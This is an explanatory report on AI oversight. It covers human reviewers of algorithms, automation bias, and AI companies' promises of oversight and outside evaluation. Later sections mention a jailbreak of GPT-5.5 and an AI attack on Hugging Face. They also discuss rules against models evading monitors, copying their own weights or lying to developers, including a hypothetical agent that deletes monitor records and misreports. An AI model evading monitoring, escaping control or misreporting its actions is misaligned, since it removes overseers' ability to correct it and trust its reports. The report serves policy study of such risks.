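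The glossary defines "alignment", "control" and "assurance" but not "oversight", even though it describes an AI agent as a system that can work "with little to no human oversight". Context usually makes the meaning clear. For instance, Casper and Mindermann write in one passage that companies first use their most capable models internally "without external oversight", and then that these models are automating oversight. The word "external" is enough to distinguish the first use, which is institutional, from the second, which is technical.

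The two kinds of oversight also affect each other there, because as models take over more of the checking, a company may understand less about its own safety process and have less to tell regulators. Casper and Mindermann suggest research on secure ways for outside authorities to track how companies use their most powerful models internally.

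## Have laws relied on human reviewers where regulators were needed?

Amoroso's argument for a duty of human oversight depends on reviewers catching errors, and governments had assumed for years that they do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 policy documents with research on how people work with algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable.

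### Forty-one policies

Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation on AI and privacy and by reading academic work and news about AI regulation. Green also looked up manuals, policies and court cases on two controversial kinds of American software. One kind predicts whether defendants will offend again, and judges see its scores before deciding on bail or a sentence. The other helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. The collection includes 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of guidance, and 10 documents about the American tools. Green sorted the documents by the main principle each gives for the human role.

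| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on federal agencies' automated decisions |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government face recognition |

These counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because the sample wasn't random. Eleven of the 20 documents in the first row are the GDPR, a related EU directive on policing, and national laws that implement the GDPR. The survey's more useful finding is that none of the policies required anyone to test, before launch, how well people and the algorithm worked together.

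An agency may be able to get around limits on "solely" automated decisions by using a clerk who, like the lender's, approves everything unread. The limits also don't cover many of the most controversial systems, because a person usually makes the final decision in courts and child welfare agencies. Twelve of the policies let people ask for human intervention, but they have to know about this right and can use it only after the harm has happened.

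Discretion gives reviewers more power, but Green cites evidence that they often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

The policies that ask for "meaningful" human input never define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should have authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm can make people trust its wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

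### What reviewers catch

In 2023, European Commission researchers ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy who make hiring and lending decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums and played a game that measured whether they would pay money back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

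About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got it from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when professionals used the fair AI and became a preference for men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The generic AI's grades influenced the professionals as much as the fair AI's did.

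Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't obeying the grades blindly. In interviews with 13 volunteers afterwards, participants generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A loan officer with the power to override the system may therefore be unwilling to do so against the lender's wishes.

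Doctors also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The exact figures may not apply in practice, because a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong 30% of the time,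 but rarer errors could be even easier to miss.

A reviewer who misses most errors may still be worth having if the corrections outweigh the good decisions he or she spoils. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of results, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means that people and AI together did better than the alternative.

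In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did a similar analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

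One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

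This is a problem for laws that rely on reviewers, since agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. But the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. A reviewer who prevents one family from losing its home and wrongly reverses two trivial decisions makes the office less accurate, yet may do more good than harm. The experiments also varied widely, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a comparison with AI working alone.

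### How a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

Green's second finding is that requiring human oversight can give the public and policymakers a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use in sentencing of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested in the next two years. The court let judges consider the scores as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

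Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no point in showing it to judges. If it is allowed to, judges have to correct errors in a tool that the court recommends for its accuracy. A judge who sees one defendant at a time also can't easily notice that the tool scores a whole group too high.

European judges have also put some trust in human involvement. According to *Better together*, rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on air passenger data and credit scores have linked fairness to human intervention.

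An agency can defend its software by pointing to a human reviewer. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a person had to review. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found through interviews that many providers of high-risk AI also focus on human oversight to reduce risk, and warned that it isn't a blanket solution.

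The evidence for this second finding is weaker than for the first. Many experiments suggest that reviewers miss errors, but Green doesn't measure whether the promise of a reviewer leads agencies to adopt software they would otherwise have rejected. Some agencies might have bought it anyway to save money.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Detroit's police used face recognition to find suspects, and officers were free to reject its matches. In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the police had arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong match, the first known arrest of this kind in the United States.

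According to Green, the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief told CBS News that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

The investigation was bad, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Out of 100 matches, a careful detective who accepted every correct match and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would accept 4 correct matches and about 10 wrong ones, so about 7 in 10 of the accepted matches would still be wrong. To protect people from a system like that, somebody has to stop the police from using it. Green therefore argues that the police leadership and the companies were more responsible for the arrest than the officers.

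In London, the academics Fussey and Murray found a similar problem with live face recognition. Police there judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. People outside the police exposed the failure in both cities. Officers who believe a wrong match don't record it as an error, so their own records would overstate the system's accuracy. But newspapers and academics can't order a police force to change its methods, so Detroit needed an institution with power over the department.

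The Detroit officers were in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system and the people who chose it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that this could happen in medicine, with both clinicians and patients taking the blame for an opaque system's failures.

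A law that requires a reviewer can create a moral crumple zone by providing somebody to blame. The reviewer may deserve part of the blame, as the detective did. Their share depends on whether they could have prevented the harm with the time, information and power their employer gave them.

### Green's remedy

Green proposes a two-stage process in which agencies justify a system before they use it. In the first stage, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions writes a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green thinks police face recognition should be one of them. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

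| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

A benefits office needs little discretion to check whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit, while a social worker needs a lot to decide whether to investigate a family. Green warns that if a trustworthy algorithm can make the first kind of decision, too much human involvement may make the results worse. The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues fit this warning.

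An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together has to show that doing so improves decisions. Researchers would first test the arrangement on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency also has to plan how it will monitor its reviewers after launch, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report in public before voting. State and federal agencies could instead invite public comments and explain how they considered those comments, as they already do for new regulations.

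The proposal's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency. A reviewer would count as ineffective until a test showed otherwise. Before any claimant at the benefits office depended on the reviewer, a trial could have shown that the reviewer caught only half of the errors.

But approval doesn't guarantee safety. Staff may work more carefully in a trial than in routine use, and a council may vote for a harmful system because it saves money or because the people it harms are unpopular. Green also says much more about how to get a system approved than about what should happen to an agency whose reviewers later stop paying attention. An inspector who could return and order changes would fill that gap.

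### When reviewers help

Green doesn't want to abolish human reviewers, who sometimes do well. In Allegheny County, where supervisors had full discretion over which reports to investigate, a study found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that people have taken over from self-driving cars in time to avoid danger, and that many users easily notice chatbots' false statements. But it also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to ignore poor advice, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

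Knowledge seems to help reviewers catch the AI's errors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Reviewers also need time. One promising method has them make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which means doing much of the work themselves. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. An employer that bought the system to save staff time may not want to pay for the hours that either measure takes.

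A reviewer's authority helps most when the reviewer can safely say no. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. In its experiment, experts assessed 280 research runs. In one arrangement, a human lead could refuse to publish flawed work, and such a refusal counted as a success. This makes sense for research, because not publishing a bad paper does little harm. But a benefits office can't count stopping a doubtful decision as a success if it leaves the claimant without money.

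The EU's AI Act is a poor example of a law that uses human reviewers in place of regulators, because it doesn't rely on reviewers alone. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check their data, keep records, and meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, and regulators can enforce these duties.

The Act may still expect too much of human reviewers. In a policy brief on the draft, Walter (2023) recommended using human supervisors only where someone had proved that they prevent harm. Walter also complained that the draft gave no consideration to supervisors' mistakes, which goes too far, because it already raised the problem of over-reliance. The final Act explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out, but the awareness it asks for is a weak remedy because the bias persists after training.

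### Could a regulator test a reviewer?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company meets Article 14. One is a checklist, which an inspector could use to check that the reviewer has been trained, that someone has explained automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an office could pass even if its reviewer approves everything.

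The inspector could instead measure how many errors the reviewer catches. This gives much better evidence but takes time and expertise in psychology. The results may not apply to a different workplace, and it isn't clear when to repeat the experiment, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough.

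An inspector could run a fairly simple experiment at the benefits office by planting 40 wrong decisions among the month's 10,000 and removing any that the reviewer misses before they reach a claimant. A reviewer who catches half of all errors should find about 20 of the planted ones, and one who catches a tenth should find about 4, so the inspector could easily tell them apart.

To estimate the catch rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the inspector would need to plant about 385 errors. That is nearly twice as many as the system makes in a month, and a reviewer who came across so many errors might start looking harder for them.

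The inspector also has to count the correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. If software chooses which cases the reviewer sees, the planted errors have to go in before that step. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

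This kind of test needs decisions with a right answer. There usually is one when the question is whether a claimant's income is below a limit, but there may not be when the question is whether a hiring decision was fair, because fairness has several definitions that can't all be met at once. An inspector could instead compare outcomes for men and women over many decisions, as Gaudeul and colleagues did, but would still need a standard for how large a difference is acceptable. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could justify afterwards whatever they had done.

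### The shared word, or misplaced faith?

Few of Green's documents seem to blur the two senses of "oversight", which is the first condition for blaming the word. Canada's directive says that "the final decision must be made by a human". The organisation that developed one bail tool told judges that they were "not required" to follow it, and the Wisconsin court wrote about judges' discretion. These phrases plainly describe a person making or checking individual decisions. Policymakers used them and still expected too much of that person, so clearer wording would probably not have changed their minds.

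The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines are an exception, because they put reviewers and regulators under one heading. Green criticises the group for presenting human oversight as essential to protecting fundamental rights while listing no banned uses. But the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act separated reviewers from regulators and banned some uses, so grouping the two in the guidelines doesn't seem to have kept either safeguard out of the law.

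The Wisconsin court comes closest to meeting the second condition, which is relying on one kind of oversight to do the other's job. It left individual judges to deal with flaws that someone could find only by testing the tool on many defendants. However, the court knew about the concerns and warned the judges about them. It seems to have overestimated what judges could do with these warnings, but there is no sign that it mistook the judges for a regulator.

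*Humanwashing* does blame language, but for a different confusion. It argues that "human in the loop" blurs the difference between being kept informed, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", and controlling what a machine does. A company could use the phrase to make someone who only watches sound like a reviewer. The paper proposes surveying people in these jobs about how they understand their role, which would help show whether the phrase misleads them.

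Misplaced faith in human reviewers explains Green's cases better. Green distinguishes human oversight from institutional approaches at the start of the study and blames an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues similarly write in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) that existing policies often assume human oversight will automatically counteract an AI's biases.

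Some agencies may also have chosen human reviewers despite knowing the evidence against relying on them, because a reviewer costs less than a thorough outside inspection and can take the blame when something goes wrong. An inspector's test could help to identify these agencies. If a reviewer caught only 4 of the 40 planted errors, an agency that had honestly trusted its reviewer would want to change the arrangement, but one that wanted somebody to blame would have little reason to.

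## What do AI companies promise when they promise oversight?

AI developers have made most of their promises about oversight voluntarily, so they decide what to promise and, usually, who gets the access needed to check. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable (International AI Safety Report; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

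### Promises to watch the model

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Part of its plan was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

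That promise was hard to check because outsiders didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had secured, and the announcement gave nobody the right to find out. OpenAI could also keep the promise while giving the team a small share of the computing power it later used. If it had secured 100 units by that July, it would owe the team 20 units, or 5 a year. If it later used 1,000 units a year, the team would get 0.5% of the total.

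Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's Jeremy Kahn then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised computing power. The pledge concerned technical oversight, but it failed for an institutional reason, because nobody could make OpenAI keep it.

Anthropic made a different kind of promise in the constitution it published in January 2026. The document describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee" AI during the current period of development. For example, Claude shouldn't hide from legitimate monitoring or resist correction, retraining or shutdown. It may disagree and refuse to take part in something,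 but it may not lie or commit sabotage to get its way.

In these passages the overseer is mainly Anthropic, whose official decision-making processes get the final say on safety. The constitution says this is because current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for Claude's training and oversight, and it concedes that the present systems are far from ideal. If Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct through those processes, Claude is supposed to stop helping and become passive, but still not deceive anyone or resist being shut down. This rule is sensible for a model whose values might be wrong, but it gives the public no way to correct Anthropic, and a model that stops helping can't investigate anyone.

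Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For models that might learn to undermine human control, Google DeepMind proposes using an automated monitor to read their reasoning, as long as they have to write it out to plan anything serious. The company acknowledges that this won't be enough once models can reason in ways people can't monitor. AISI's findings about unwritten reasoning suggest that developers may have to deal with this fairly soon.

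Google DeepMind's framework gives outsiders only a small role. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. The company judges whether these conditions are met, and the framework doesn't require it to share the information even if they are.

### A committee and a letter

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in the same month that Superalignment lost its leaders. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member until September 2024, when OpenAI put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge and made the committee independent of the company's managers. The committee can delay a model's release, which is considerably more power than Cullen and Brennan's fund directors had, but it remains part of OpenAI.

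The attorneys general of California and Delaware have since strengthened the board's obligations. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), they secured 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation. The campaign thinks the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Because OpenAI made this promise to the attorneys general, somebody outside the company can go to court if OpenAI breaks it. But the standard is vague. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a hurried release would serve it.

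In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special forms of corporate governance would not change this. "Oversight" here clearly means the institutional kind, which the signatories thought was missing.

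Their argument was that the companies knew a lot about the risks of their models but had few duties to tell governments. Staff could have told the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes. Much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to promise four things:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over safety concerns
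- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed

An employee with these rights would be a good fire alarm, but couldn't order a company to do anything.

### Evaluators inside the building

Outside evaluators had mostly tested models on the company's terms. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test (METR, 2026).

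Government testers were in a similar position. In April, AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that everyone therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word. Companies can also decline testing, because it is voluntary. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute.

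That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what other companies did. Altman soon promised employee-like access at OpenAI too, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI systems.

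Both companies, however, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets, Stan (2026) reported in October in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

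OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published their terms, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
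| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Much like an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
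| What the evaluators may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

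Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker pledge to work with outside evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's promise. The criticism is fair, although six weeks of limited access is more than outsiders had before.

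Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week during training, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI make the most useful thing an employee says much harder to publish by declining to confirm it.

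The term "embedded assessor" covers quite different jobs. Goodfire will provide technical oversight as an outside specialist, studying what happens inside OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, which is closer to the work of the auditor who checked whether the benefits office's reviewer was catching errors. METR will assess both the model and the people monitoring it, by looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

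The arrangement may also improve the board's oversight. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its unredacted findings and can take disagreements over access or redactions directly to the committee. Unlike Cullen and Brennan's fund directors, OpenAI's directors will have at least one account that the people they oversee didn't write.

Money creates less of a conflict of interest than it could. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for other research. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up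 this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators.

### A report with most of the evidence missing

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published the second judgment.

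METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's work accounted for most of the acceleration.

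The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusion from evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

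A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see that evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have reasons not to publish the material, but said it could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

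Anthropic has reason to be cautious, because every extra copy raises the risk of a leak. If leaked methods sped up its competitors, the public might be less safe. But Byrne's offer would address much of that concern, and Anthropic had already chosen to show the evidence to METR, though it has not agreed to show it to the committee.

### What binding rules add

A law can impose duties on a company without its consent. Three sets of rules apply, or will soon apply, to developers of frontier models.

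The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble SB 53 more closely.

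| | EU Code of Practice and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| On evading monitoring | Companies must consider a model's capability to "evade human oversight" | Covers a model that deceives its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Much the same test as California's |
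| Who receives reports | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

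The European and Californian rules treat evasion differently. Under the European Code, a company must assess in advance whether its model could escape human oversight, and describe the assessment in a report to the AI Office. If the model then deceives its monitors but causes no serious harm, the company may not have to report an incident. But it must report a serious security breach within five days, and such breaches include a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control.

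California requires an AI developer to report deception by its model, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. For example, if a coding agent inside an AI company deleted the records that its monitor reads and then reported that nothing had happened, the company might have to notify the state. The company would still make the first judgement about whether the risk had materially increased.

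"Human oversight" has a slightly different meaning in the Code than in Article 14 of the AI Act, which is about reviewers. The Code covers a model's ability to evade monitoring, which it might do while still with its developer, long before any customer uses it. A company could appoint excellent reviewers at every bank and hospital without addressing this risk.

These laws make outside accountability depend on technical oversight, because a company can report only the deception it detects. A regulator that receives no reports can't tell a well-behaved model from one whose deception went undetected, unless it also examines how well the company's monitoring works. The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a model, while California's law relies more on what companies disclose.

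SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it implements the framework. If OpenAI had put its 20% pledge in such a framework, California's attorney general could have investigated whether the team had received the promised computing power. A $1 million fine is too small to deter a company of that size, but an investigation might. The law also partly grants what the 2024 letter asked for by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and barring them from retaliating against certain employees. The ban on retaliation covers staff who work on managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who reported a danger might not be protected.

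### Manheim's charge

David Manheim, who wrote *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* with Homewood, accuses AI companies of claiming oversight without showing how it happens. Companies announce that they audit their models or keep people in the loop, but they rarely explain who or what does the monitoring, which failures it is meant to catch, how many it misses, or what happens when it catches one. Manheim thinks that nobody has shown real oversight for almost any use of AI, and that for some systems it may not be possible.

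Manheim is harsher about frontier models, arguing that their developers haven't listed the possible failures clearly enough for a person watching a model to be sure of recognising one. Instead, software looks for a vague set of things the model ought to refuse. When the public discovers a glaring failure, such as a chatbot that flatters everyone, the company makes another adjustment. Manheim wants companies that claim oversight to document it in detail.

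The companies' best reply is that they have started to do so, and to let outsiders check. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to assess:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests don't bring out such behaviour
- models haven't attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

These claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, and Apollo will say which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already said that outside tests help validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots.

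Anthropic says it does not publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets outside evaluators see this information and report their reasoned conclusions. When it announced its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" without lessening it, and that it is still responsible for keeping its models safe.

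This answers part of the charge well. But it covers certain models, training runs and internal tests for a few months, while most people encounter AI in ordinary products. A hospital that buys an AI system would still want to know how many outputs anyone checks and how often the checks fail, and the evaluators' reports may not include this.

The science may not support the reply either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees valuable roles for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of alignment only because it learned to game such tests in training. If Cotra is right, a company could document its oversight as fully as Manheim wants, give Apollo every file, and still not know whether the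 oversight works. The documents would at least show which methods the company was relying on, so others could criticise those methods.

### Could a reader be misled, and was anyone?

Most of these promises are fairly clear to somebody who reads the terms, but someone who sees only a headline or the word "oversight" is more likely to misunderstand them.

| Commitment | Who watches what | Who outside can check | The likeliest misreading |
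|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Researchers and AI systems watch models | Nobody | That the promised resources were guaranteed |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic watches Claude | Evaluators, with Anthropic's consent | That "human oversight" includes regulators |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The company and its software watch models | Authorities, if the company informs them | That governments are sure to hear of serious risks |
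| OpenAI's safety committee | Directors watch managers and releases | Two attorneys general, on some duties | That "independent" means outside OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Outside evaluators watch models and the company | Readers, apart from redacted evidence | That METR has a regulator's powers |
| OpenAI's assessors | Outside evaluators watch selected models and tests | Readers, apart from redacted evidence | That they see whatever employees see |

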